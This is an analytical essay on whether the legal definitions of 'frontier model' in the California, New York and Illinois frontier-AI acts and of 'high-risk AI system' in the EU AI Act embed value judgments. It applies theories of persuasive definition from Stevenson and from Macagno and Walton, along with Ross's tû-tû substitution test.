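# Whether Legal Definitions of "Frontier Model" and "High-Risk AI System" Carry Hidden Value Judgments, and How to Test Them

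## What the definitions say and what a persuasive definition is

Laws on artificial intelligence rarely apply to all of it. California, New York and Illinois have each passed an act since 2025 that puts duties on the developers of "frontier models". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate sets of duties for "high-risk AI systems" and for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Each law defines what its terms cover, mostly by conditions that look technical, such as an amount of computing or a list of uses. The terms themselves sound more like judgments. "High-risk AI system" sounds like a warning even to someone who has never read its definition, and "frontier model" suggests a machine at the limit of what anyone can build. Whether such definitions carry hidden value judgments depends on their wording, on how readers understand them, and on how well their conditions match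 the danger or power that the terms suggest.

### From a number to a duty

A statute of this kind imposes duties in three steps. First, it sets defining conditions, which are facts that must hold. Anything that meets them gets a label, which is the word or phrase the statute defines. Other clauses then attach duties to that label.

Suppose a company trains a language model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform while adjusting a model's internal numbers to fit data, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. At 10^15 operations a second, one chip would need more than 6,000 years for this run, while 20,000 chips working together would need a little under four months.

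California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. The act, archived by AGORA as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, have general output, and be adaptable to many tasks. A general-purpose language model meets these conditions. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model trained with 0.8 × 10^26 operations in the original run and 0.3 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold.

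So the model is a frontier model and the company is a "frontier developer". By the time it releases the model, the company must publish a transparency report, including the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is also a "large frontier developer". It must then write, publish and follow a safety framework, and send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

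None of these definitions tests what the model can do. The act even covers a developer that has only started the training run and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so the label "frontier developer" can apply before there is a finished model to examine. Developers assess danger later, as one of their duties under the act.

The act also uses the label to define other terms. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a *frontier model* will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" in this sense, whatever it does. Yet in the act's findings, the legislature uses the phrase in its broader, ordinary sense when it warns that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose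 significant catastrophic risk" in the future.

### Four terms

SB 53's clause on frontier models is a statutory definition, which fixes what a term means for the purposes of one law. A town's noise ordinance does the same when it defines "night" as 11 p.m. to 7 a.m.

A stipulative definition sets how a word will be used, rather than reporting how people already use it. For example, a recipe might begin with "a cup here means 250 millilitres." This definition may be inconvenient, but it cannot be false, because it makes no claim about cups in general.

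SB 53's definition of "frontier model" is not quite a pure stipulation. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition so that the term "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A pure stipulation, such as a recipe's definition of a cup, would need no such review. The requirement makes sense only if "frontier" keeps its ordinary meaning and the threshold of 10^26 operations is a stand-in for it that can become outdated.

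A word's evaluative meaning is the praise, condemnation or warning it conveys, as distinct from what it describes. For example, "thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same person, but only "thrifty" is a compliment.

A persuasive definition changes what a word applies to while keeping the approval or disapproval the word carries. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson coined the term in 1938. For example, a coach might tell a team that real courage means admitting when you are tired. The players already admire courage, so if they accept the definition, they will admire reporting fatigue instead of playing through it, even though the coach has given no argument that reporting fatigue is admirable.

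To count as persuasive, a statutory definition must meet the same requirements. Its label must already carry praise or a warning, the defining conditions must change what the label ordinarily covers, and the label must keep that praise or warning under the new definition. "Night" in the noise ordinance does not qualify, since the word carries hardly any of either. "High-risk" plainly carries a warning. "Frontier" is harder to classify because it suggests exceptional capability, which a regulator may see as a reason for caution and a sales department as a selling point.

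### The wording now in force

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the act adopted California's definition of covered models, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that revenue has replaced compute as the test of a "large" developer. The act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

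Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its definitions and thresholds are close to those of the other two states, and its main addition is a mandatory independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the official text, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the figures of 50 people and one billion dollars.

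The current European text is the AI Act as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. In the table, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

| Law | Label | Defining conditions | Who is bound | Main duties |
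|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier model | Foundation model; more than 10^26 operations in training, later modifications included | Frontier developers; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published safety framework and risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier model | As in California | Frontier developers; more duties above a revenue line | Disclosures; incident reports; for large developers, a published framework that they must follow |
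| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028) | Frontier model | Closely tracks California and New York | Frontier developers, above all large ones | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours; risk summaries; independent audit |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (duties since 2 August 2025) | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations; or a Commission decision | Providers of the model | Evaluation with adversarial testing; assessment and mitigation of systemic risks |
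| EU AI Act, Article 6 (from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products) | High-risk AI system | A use on the Annex III list, with exceptions; or a safety role in certain regulated products, or being such a product | Providers; some duties on deployers | Risk management; data quality; technical documentation; quality management; conformity assessment |

The three state acts are nearly the same. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes the same two tiers of developer, with heavier duties on the large ones. The acts differ mostly in the duties they attach. Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026), and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort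 to Regulate Frontier AI*).

The European rule on models adds a step that the American acts lack. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the condition for the label is "high impact capabilities" rather than compute itself, but the Act presumes a model has these capabilities once its training passes 10^25 operations. *Recital 111*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, then links capability to danger. It says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so a model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones should count as presenting them. The rule thus uses a single number to infer capability from compute, and then risk from capability. These inferences are easy to forget. For example, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the capability condition the heading "Compute threshold condition".

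A provider can rebut the presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it presents no systemic risk despite the compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). SB 53's definition allows no such rebuttal because it makes no claim about capability or risk that a developer could disprove. The EU threshold is also ten times lower, so a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is presumed to be a model "with systemic risk" in the EU but is not a frontier model in California.

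The high-risk label, by contrast, depends on how a system is used, not on compute. *Article 6* of the EU AI Act sets out two routes to the label. One is through Annex III, which lists eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines* summarises. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and does only a limited kind of work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt.

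The other route applies to products already covered by EU safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check that it meets the legal requirements).

The omnibus narrowed this product route because, according to its recitals, the old definition of "safety component" risked stretching the high-risk class "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, a program that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, but one that shortens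 waiting times normally would not. The omnibus also moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Its stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Neither reason implies that hiring software had become less risky.

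These conditions are less neutral than an operation count because someone has to judge whether a risk of harm is "significant" or whether a failure "would endanger" people. So "high-risk" looks more like a finding about the system and less like a label, at least where a provider invokes the exception or the safety test. A system that is just on the list gets the label without anyone judging it individually.

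### Three things "smuggling in values" could mean

Someone who complains that a definition smuggles in values may mean that it contains an open policy choice, an implied finding or a hidden duty. Evidence has to be sorted by which of these it bears on. A survey of how readers react to "high-risk" can reveal an implied finding but not a hidden duty, while a close reading of the clauses can reveal a hidden duty but not an implied finding.

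An open policy choice is a decision about whom to burden, and every scope clause involves one. Suppose two companies train identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations, and one has yearly revenue of $400 million and the other $600 million. The models are equally dangerous, but SB 53 requires only the richer company to publish a safety framework. The legislature chose whom to burden and gave its reason in the findings, which was to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A California State Assembly committee analysis also openly described the targets as developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". One can think the line unfair or badly placed, but "smuggling" is the wrong word for a value judgment stated in the act itself.

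An implied finding is a conclusion that a label suggests but nobody reached. "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk" is the clearest candidate among the labels in the table. A newspaper reader who sees the phrase next to a model's name will probably assume that someone tested the model and found the risk, when its training may only have passed 10^25 operations. The EU's legislators concluded in the recital that very capable models bring systemic risks, but nobody may have reached a conclusion about that particular model. This objection is weaker against the Annex III list, because the legislators judged the specific uses and gave providers of most systems a way to show that their system does no serious harm.

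The term "frontier model" implies more about a model's rank than its danger. It suggests that the model is among the most advanced, but a model trained with more than 10^26 operations keeps the label even after better models overtake it. California's yearly review is meant to address this, but it produces only recommendations, and the threshold stays the same until the legislature changes it.

A hidden duty is an obligation placed inside a definition, where a legislator who checks the "shall" clauses may miss it. The definition of "frontier model" contains none, since its one "shall" only governs how to count operations. The definition of "frontier AI framework" comes closer to containing one. SB 53 defines the term as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a later clause requires large developers to implement and comply with such a framework. Together,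 these provisions require a company to run protocols for mitigating catastrophic risk, and the word "mitigate" comes from the definition. Little is hidden, though, because the later clause also has its own item on mitigations.

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a provider who concludes that a system on the Annex III list is *not* high-risk must still document that assessment before selling the system, and must register the system in an EU database. The omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the obligation to register. Article 6 is titled "Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems", but it also places duties on providers whose systems it doesn't classify as high-risk.

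## Philosophical arguments on whether a stipulated definition can persuade

A legislature can define "high-risk" however it likes without the definition being false. Whether the definition can still persuade depends on how words convey praise or warning, and philosophers have given two rival accounts of this. On one account, the warning is a feeling that the word tends to produce, while on the other it is an argument that the hearer completes.

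### Stevenson's two kinds of meaning

Charles Stevenson set out the first account in his 1938 article and in the book *Ethics and Language* (1944). He held that a word's meaning is its tendency to produce responses in its hearers. Beliefs about the thing described make up the word's descriptive meaning, and feelings and attitudes make up its emotive meaning. "Elderly maid" and "old spinster" can describe the same woman of 59, but the second phrase tends to evoke contempt for her.

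A definition can change a word's descriptive meaning while leaving its emotive meaning alone. *Persuasive Definitions* (Macagno and Walton, 2008) reprints in full Stevenson's best-known example, a conversation about a man with little schooling. The first speaker says that the man lacks culture because his sentences are rough and his literary references obvious. The second speaker grants most of this, but replies that "culture" in its true and full sense means "imaginative sensitivity and originality", which the man has. Neither speaker has learned anything new about him or given a reason to admire originality, but "culture" was already a term of praise, and the new definition applies it to him.

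Stevenson called the opposite move a quasi-definition, in which the word still covers the same things but the attitude to them changes. In his example, a speaker announces that blackguards are the most sincere and interesting people imaginable, and that honest men are tedious. "Blackguard" still applies to the same scoundrels, but the speaker wants the listener to like them. According to *The Importance and Trickiness of Definitional Strategies in Legal and Political Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2015), a quasi-definition selects the features of a thing that favour one value judgment and leaves out those that conflict with it.

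The two AI labels may fall on different sides of the distinction between quasi-definitions and persuasive definitions. A company that advertises a "frontier model" uses the phrase to boast. If a law then applies the phrase to much the same models and ties it to incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, readers may start to read it as a warning. That would be closer to a quasi-definition, because the attitude changes while the phrase still covers much the same models. "High-risk" is the better candidate for a persuasive definition, because the phrase is a warning from the start and the law decides which systems it covers.

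In a 2001 paper on public policy arguments, Douglas Walton repeats four conditions for a successful persuasive definition, which an earlier commentator, Aomi, drew from Stevenson's theory. The word must have strong emotive connotations, and its descriptive meaning must be vague enough to manipulate. Naive listeners must not notice that the descriptive meaning has changed, and the emotive meaning must survive the change. "High-risk" easily meets the first two conditions, while "frontier" has weaker emotive connotations. The third condition makes it harder to accuse a statute of persuasive definition, because the legislature prints the new meaning in the law.

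### The argument written out

In a companion paper, *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, Macagno and Walton (2008) object that Stevenson named an effect without explaining it. If a word's meaning is its effect, the word means something different to each person it affects differently. They also argue that a feeling doesn't explain how a listener gets from a word to a conclusion.

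On this account, a loaded word is the starting point of an argument with an unstated premise. Someone who shouts "You are a heretic!" wants the audience to conclude that the accused is a bad person. The conclusion follows only if heretics are bad, which the speaker leaves out because the audience already believes it. An audience that admired heretics would take the same words as praise.

Macagno and Walton build the argument from two standard patterns. In the argument from verbal classification, a thing has property F, whatever has F can be classified as G, and so the thing is G. In the argument from values, something people judge good or bad is then treated as a reason for or against a goal. A persuasive definition changes the classification and relies on a value that both sides already share. In the conversation about culture, both speakers think culture is good, but they use the word for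 two different qualities.

Applied to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the argument for "frontier model" goes like this:

1. This foundation model took more than 10^26 operations to train.
2. A foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train is a frontier model. (SB 53's definition)
3. So this is a frontier model.
4. Frontier models are among the most capable in existence. (*not in the definition*)
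5. Models that capable are dangerous. (*not in the definition*)
6. So this model is dangerous, which is a reason to support special duties on its developer.

For "high-risk AI system", take a program that profiles job applicants in order to rank them, so that the exemption for harmless systems is not available:

1. This program profiles job applicants and ranks them.
2. A system with that use is a high-risk AI system. (Article 6 and Annex III of the EU AI Act)
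3. So this program is a high-risk AI system.
4. High-risk AI systems are dangerous. (*not in the definition*)
5. So this program is dangerous, which is a reason to support special duties on its provider.

The second argument uses "high-risk" in two senses, which logicians call the fallacy of four terms. In step 3, it means only that the program has a listed use and no exemption. In step 4, it has its ordinary English meaning, so the claim that high-risk systems are dangerous seems too obvious to count as a premise. Repairing the argument requires using the statutory sense in both steps. Step 4 would then read, "AI systems with a listed use and no exemption are dangerous." That may well be true, but it is a claim about hiring software and everything else on the list, and it needs to be defended. The substitution test, which replaces the label with a meaningless word, exposes the same gap.

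The argument from "frontier model" needs two extra premises, one linking rank to capability and another linking capability to danger, while the argument from "high-risk" needs only one. "Frontier model" can also support a sales pitch, which is hard to imagine for "high-risk". A sales department can accept steps 1 to 4, add that the most capable models are worth paying for, and conclude that customers should buy this one.

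A premise missing from a definition may still appear elsewhere in the law, so a critic who calls it hidden should first read the recitals or findings. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, for example, comes close to step 5 of the first argument, but its claim is about very capable models in general, while step 6 is about one particular model.

The two accounts call for different evidence. If Stevenson is right, a definition persuades through readers' responses to it, so testing whether it persuades requires evidence from readers. A critic can instead find the faulty step by analyzing the text if Macagno and Walton are right. Their account is more useful to a drafter, who can defend the missing premise or choose a less loaded label. But finding an argument in the text doesn't show that any reader has followed it.

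### How a statutory definition binds

Ordinary speakers can refuse a definition. The second speaker in Stevenson's dialogue cannot make the first call the unschooled man cultured, but a legislature can impose a definition within its own law. In *Definitions in law* (2010), Macagno classes statutory definitions as performatives, utterances that, like "I promise", do something instead of describing something. They bind both the legislator and the people subject to the law, and they override ordinary meaning. Under the law of burglary, for instance, a thief can make an "entry" into a granary by boring a hole in its floor and letting the grain run into sacks below.

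*The Power of Definitions* (Walton and Macagno, 2015) retells *Regina v. Ojibway*, a case two law students invented as satire. Fred Ojibway, who has had to pledge his saddle to repay a debt, rides his pony through a park with a feather pillow in place of the saddle. The pony breaks a leg, and he shoots it. Prosecutors charge him under an act that forbids killing birds and defines a bird as a two-legged animal covered with feathers.

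The pony has feathers on its back, and the court counts it as two-legged because it treats two legs as a minimum. The defence cites an expert who says the animal was a pony, but the court holds that the question is whether it was a bird in law. The defence then points to the pony's iron shoes. The court replies that how an animal dresses is not its concern, and finds Ojibway guilty.

Walton and Macagno conclude from the parody that a legal definition can be hard to argue against once it is in place. The parody is less useful as evidence about persuasion. The definition binds Ojibway, but it doesn't change what anyone believes or feels about ponies, because the result is so far from what "bird" ordinarily means. A label such as "high-risk" is more likely to persuade, because much of what it covers in law could plausibly be high-risk in the ordinary sense too. The absurd result is also partly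 the invented court's fault, since two legs and feathers are a decent test for birds and the court had to read the test perversely to include a pony.

A definition can also decide who has to prove what. Macagno describes a Tennessee case, *State v. Page*, in which a teenager hit someone once with a baseball bat and killed him. Murder required a "knowing" killing. The defence argued that this meant the defendant had to be aware that the blow was reasonably certain to kill, while the prosecution argued that he only had to be aware of the nature of his conduct. With the same physical evidence, it is far easier to prove that a teenager knew he was swinging a bat than that he foresaw a death.

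The EU's presumption about models above 10^25 operations moves the burden in a similar way, because a provider who disagrees has to produce the evidence. A Californian developer cannot contest the label that way and has to persuade the legislature to change the law if it wants a harmless model exempted.

Legislators have the authority to stipulate a definition, but only for the purposes of their own law. A politician who tells reporters that a company "makes high-risk AI" is using the ordinary word, whether or not the company's product is on the law's list. The chapter *the acts and strategies of defining* (2013) examines an argument in which Barack Obama relied on a new meaning of "hostility" that he had no authority to stipulate. Because he took the meaning for granted instead of proposing it, he avoided having to defend it. *Definitions in Politics and Social Life* (Walton and Macagno,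 2015) contrasts courts, which limit how far anyone can stretch a loaded definition, with ordinary political argument, where no one enforces such a limit.

### Can a definition mislead once it is stated?

Defenders of statutory labels can reasonably reply that a stipulation is neither true nor false, so it cannot give anyone a false belief. *Is Every Definition Persuasive?* (Pruś and Aberdein, 2022) quotes the philosopher Richard Robinson, who called persuasive definition "at best a mistake and at worst a lie" because it gets people to change their valuations while they think they are correcting their knowledge of the facts. A statute that explicitly defines "frontier model" for its own purposes does not mislead people in this way, because anyone can look up what the phrase covers, which is set by a number.

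Walton accepted part of this. Pruś and Aberdein report that he thought someone who widens the meaning of "cultured" and is open about the intention is not deceiving anyone, only making a proposal that others can accept or reject.

A stipulated definition can't be false, but it can still mislead people who have read it. Suppose a hospital defines "urgent" patients as those who arrived before noon, and every nurse has read the definition. Three weeks later, a nurse who sees "urgent" on a chart may still rush to the patient. She has made a mistake, and the hospital's choice of word helped to cause it, although nobody told her anything untrue.

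Walton follows Stevenson in claiming that people often agree to a new descriptive meaning without realising that the old associations still influence them. If so, stating a definition is not enough to cancel a word's emotive meaning, and a persuasive definition can work even on people who know the word has been redefined.

The closest parallel to the AI labels comes from political science. In a 1968 book, Samuel Huntington classed South Africa, then at the height of apartheid, as a society with low "systemic frustration" and therefore a "satisfied society". When the mathematician Serge Lang attacked the classification, Huntington told a magazine that the phrase was a technical term meaning that people were for some reason not protesting, whether their lot was good, fair or awful. Macagno and Walton treat the case as an implicit redefinition. A statute is more open, since its definition comes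 with the law rather than in a later interview. But the technical meaning would have been an odd defence even if the book had stated it at the start, because readers would still wonder why Huntington chose the word "satisfied" for people who might be miserable and silent.

SB 53's findings use "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, even though the act defines the term differently. This example shows how easily a term's ordinary meaning can return after a law redefines it, but a single case is little evidence of how often readers revert to that meaning.

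The legal theorist Adriano Zambon, writing about the definition of "consumer" in Italian law, argues that interpreters should prefer the reading closest to the word's main ordinary meaning, because a legal system works well only if legal and ordinary language stay connected. If judges read "high-risk" this way, they will have a reason to keep harmless systems out of the class, and the label will mislead people less. The label will also be much harder to defend as a mere stipulation, because its ordinary meaning will help determine which systems it covers.

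So the objection answers the charge that a definition is false, and careful readers such as compliance lawyers, who have the clause in front of them, probably won't be misled. People who see the label in a headline are much more likely to be. Surveys and experiments could measure how many of them take "high-risk" to report a finding.

### If every definition is persuasive

Another defence is that the charge applies to every definition. The rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa holds that people who propose a new definition are always trying to influence how others act, so virtually all such definitions are persuasive. On this view, the definitions of "frontier model" and of "night" in a noise ordinance are both persuasive, and this is no objection to either, because laws are supposed to affect what people do.

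Pruś and Aberdein reject the claim that every definition is actually persuasive. If it were true, they argue, the category would be useless, and definitions would differ only in degree. One of their counterexamples is a dictionary definition of a full English breakfast that lists bacon, fried egg, baked beans and so on, which is not meant to win an argument. Somebody could perhaps use it persuasively in a strange enough dispute, but this makes it only potentially persuasive. In their view, persuasiveness depends on context and can't be determined from wording alone. A definition is persuasive when someone puts it forward to support a claim in a discussion and an alternative definition exists.

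Both AI labels could be defined differently. The EU's compute threshold for general-purpose models is a tenth of California's, and a legislature could define "frontier" by test results instead of compute. Whether anyone is using the definition to support a claim can change over time. While a bill is under debate, its sponsor may well use the definition to support the disputed claim that frontier models need special rules. After the bill is enacted, a compliance officer uses the same definition to find out whether a report is due. By this criterion, the definition can stop being persuasive even if its wording stays the same, and it can become persuasive again when somebody quotes it in a campaign.

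The criterion is broad enough to count "night means 11 p.m. to 7 a.m." as persuasive whenever a bar owner and a neighbour are fighting over the hours, even though "night" carries almost no praise or warning. A narrower scheme by Aberdein, which Pruś and Aberdein reproduce, is more helpful for a question about hidden value judgments. It classifies definitions by which of four things they change: the term itself, its tone (roughly, Stevenson's emotive meaning), its sense (the idea it expresses) and its reference (the things it applies to). A persuasive definition keeps the term and the tone but changes the sense, the reference or both.

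The definition of "high-risk AI system" is persuasive in this scheme if the term keeps its tone. It changes the term's sense from "likely to do serious harm" to "has a listed use or a safety role", and presumably changes its reference too, since no list will match the ordinary idea exactly. If the European legislators had written "Annex III system" instead, the definition would not be persuasive, because the term itself would have changed, though the duties could have stayed the same.

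Even if Schiappa were right, critics would only have to stop using "persuasive" as an accusation and stop treating the mere presence of a value judgment as a fault. The latter is a mistake anyway, because legislatures are supposed to make value judgments. Critics could still ask which conclusion a label encourages and whether anyone has defended the premise behind it.

### Walton's test for public definitions

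Walton wrote in 2001 that an exact rule for separating legitimate from illegitimate persuasive definitions was "too much to hope for". His working proposal was to judge a definition by the purpose it is meant to serve in its context, and to treat persuasive definitions as arguments. The audience may then ask critical questions, offer a counter-definition, or insist on keeping the existing usage.

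Some of his cases involved a lot of money. As Pruś and Aberdein recount, Ronald Reagan used "truly needy" when cutting social benefits, and the first President Bush introduced a definition of "wetlands" that opened some of them to developers. The wetlands case resembles an AI threshold more closely, because "wetland" sounds like a scientific term and the dispute was over where its boundary lay.

Pruś and Aberdein turn the proposal into four rules: a definition used in a discussion counts as an argument, the definer bears the burden of proof, the definer must have a sufficient reason for replacing the existing meaning, and the context must allow persuasion. A legislative debate clearly allows persuasion. The definitions clause of an enacted law is a more doubtful case, since people read it to learn what they must do and do not expect advocacy there.

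The rule about the burden of proof seems to conflict with Macagno's account, in which an enacted definition binds people who never accepted it, mostly because the two apply at different times. Critics can make the drafter justify the choice of 10^26 operations and the word "frontier" before the vote, but afterwards the developer has to comply and critics have to find someone willing to reopen the question. California's yearly review is one chance to reopen it, at least for the threshold. Walton's questions therefore belong in the drafting stage, when an unsatisfactory answer can still lead to a change in the text.

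A drafter's obvious reason for defining "frontier model" by compute is that operations are easier to count than capabilities. This explains why the definition uses a number, but it doesn't show that models above the number are more capable or more dangerous than those below it. Showing that requires evidence about the models, which analyzing the word "frontier" can't provide. For "high-risk", it requires evidence of how much harm the listed systems do compared with unlisted ones.

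Whether the listed systems are dangerous is a separate question from how readers understand the label "high-risk". If the systems are dangerous, a reader who mistakes the label for a finding reaches a true conclusion by a bad argument. If many of them are harmless but every reader knows that "high-risk" only means "on the list", the law burdens some providers needlessly but misleads nobody. The charge that a definition smuggles in a value judgment is most serious when the label gives readers a false belief about the systems it covers, and showing this requires evidence about both the systems and the readers.

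## Checks on the text: a meaningless label and the drafting manuals

A critic can test how much of a statute's case depends on the choice of label using only the statute's text. The critic replaces the label with a meaningless word and sees which conclusions still follow. The critic can also compare the two AI laws with the rules for good definitions in official drafting manuals.

### A word that could be any sound

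The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published *Tû-tû* in Danish in 1951 and in two English versions in 1957. He invented a tribe called the Noît-cif, who live on the Noîsulli Islands (the names are "fiction" and "illusion" spelled backwards). They believe that a person becomes *tû-tû* by meeting his mother-in-law, killing a totem animal or eating food prepared for the chief. Anyone who is *tû-tû* must undergo a ceremony of purification.

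Ross held that the word "tû-tû" refers to nothing at all. Bartosz Brożek, in *On tû-tû* (2015), reconstructs his argument from two of the tribe's rules:

1. If a person has eaten the chief's food, that person is tû-tû.
2. If a person is tû-tû, that person must undergo purification.

If "tû-tû" means "has done one of the three forbidden things", the first rule is empty, because it amounts to "anyone who has eaten the chief's food has done one of the three forbidden things". If the word means "must undergo purification", the second rule is empty instead. A defender could make both rules informative by giving the word a different meaning in each, but then reasoning from the first to the second would again commit the fallacy of four terms. Ross concluded that the word has no meaning of its own, so any other sound could replace it.

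The word does save the tribe some rules, though. Suppose that being tû-tû also makes a person unfit for combat and for hunting. With the word, the tribe needs six rules, three for how people become tû-tû and three for what happens to them. Without it, the tribe needs nine, because each cause must be linked to each consequence separately. *Legal concepts as inferential nodes and ontological categories* (Sartor, 2009) reports that Anders Wedberg made the general point at about the same time. Linking *m* conditions directly to *n* consequences takes *m × n* rules, while linking them through a single word takes *m + n*. Ross thought that "ownership" works the same way, since it connects purchase, inheritance and so on with the rights to use a thing, sell it or give it away.

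"High-risk AI system" has this middle position in the AI Act. Annex III has eight areas, and providers have at least five main duties, from risk management to conformity assessment. Pairing each area with each duty would take 40 rules. The label reduces them to 13, one for each area and one for each duty.

But the label doesn't reduce the number of rules that someone has to justify. If a lender asks why its credit-checking software needs a quality-management system, explaining why power stations need one won't help, even though critical infrastructure is on the same list. There are 40 such questions, and "because it's high-risk" seems to answer all of them without justifying any of the rules.

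Brożek objects that Ross's reasoning would make even the word "food" meaningless if mangoes are food and food must be shared. Sartor adds that people can often rewrite a theory without one of its terms, which shows only that there are several ways to describe the same subject. Both objections seem right, but they concern Ross's claim about meaning. A reader can still take a label out of a law and work out who has which obligations.

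### Two criteria for a definition

Logicians have worked out what a definition must do to count as a pure stipulation. In the simplest case it has the form

T(x) if and only if D(x),

where T is the term and D stands for the defining conditions. In SB 53, T(x) is "x is a frontier model" and D(x) is "x is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives two criteria for a definition. The first is eliminability, which requires that we can rewrite any sentence containing the term as an equivalent sentence without it. The second is conservativeness, or non-creativity, which requires that the definition not let us prove any sentence that lacks the term and that we couldn't prove before. The entry's example is that a mere stipulation should not let us establish new things about the moon.

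The formula meets both criteria if T is a new word and D contains neither T nor any unspecified quantity. Suppose "frontier model" meant "a model more capable than model *y*", without specifying *y*. A model of middling capability would be a frontier model if *y* is an old system but not if *y* is the latest, so the definition contradicts itself. The ordinary phrase "at the frontier" similarly leaves the date unspecified. A threshold of 10^26 operations avoids this problem.

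SB 53 meets the first criterion because its labels can be replaced without changing its legal effect. According to Plural Policy's copy of the official digest, a large frontier developer must write, implement and publish a framework. Without the labels, the rule is roughly that anyone who has trained or started to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and whose group took in more than $500 million last year, must write, follow and publish protocols. These must address the risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. This version is clumsier, but none of its words sound like advertising.

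A definition that creates a duty by itself breaks the second criterion. Imagine that the clause read, "A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its developer must encrypt it." From this clause alone it follows that

if D(x), then the developer of x must encrypt x.

This sentence doesn't contain the phrase "frontier model", and nobody could have derived the sentence before the clause existed. The imagined clause is therefore a proper definition with a rule attached. An act as a whole creates duties, and readers look for them in its operative sections, but the criterion applies to the definition on its own.

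A loaded label can break the same criterion without creating any duty. The formula is safe only if T is a new word, and "high-risk" is an old one. English speakers already believe something like this:

if x is high-risk, then x is likely to do serious harm.

Under the statutory definition, an AI system with a listed use and no exemption is high-risk. Together with the belief that "high-risk" means likely to do serious harm, this implies that *AI systems with a listed use and no exemption are likely to do serious harm*. That is a factual claim that doesn't contain the word "high-risk", but its only support is a definition and a belief about what a word means. Readers would have no such belief about a nonsense word.

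This kind of creativity isn't always a fault. The philosopher Robert Brandom, whom Sartor quotes, discusses "boche", an old insult that lets a speaker infer "he is cruel" from "he is German". Brandom objects to this inference because nobody can defend it, not because it is new, since a useful concept may also bring new inferences. If his view is right, a critic who finds that "high-risk" lets readers infer something about hiring software has found a claim that the law's supporters need to defend, but not yet a mistake.

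### The substitution test on the two laws

Let a *morv* be whatever SB 53 calls a frontier model. The substitution has to apply throughout the act, so "frontier developer" becomes "morv developer".

1. A morv is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
2. A developer that releases a new morv must publish a transparency report.
3. This company is releasing a new foundation model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.
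4. So this company must publish a transparency report.

Every step still holds. The requirements for incident reports and safety frameworks still follow, and a compliance officer could work from the new text without trouble.

The justification fares worse. "These companies need oversight because they develop frontier models" sounds like a reason, while "these companies need oversight because they develop morvs" only invites the question of what is wrong with morvs. The answer has to be a factual premise, which for SB 53 is roughly this:

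*Foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations are much more likely than other models to contribute to catastrophic harm.*

The act's supporters came close to stating it. The California State Assembly committee analysis describes frontier models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. If size means training compute, morvs are the largest nearly by definition. Calling them the most powerful is a claim about what they can do, which depends on how well compute tracks capability.

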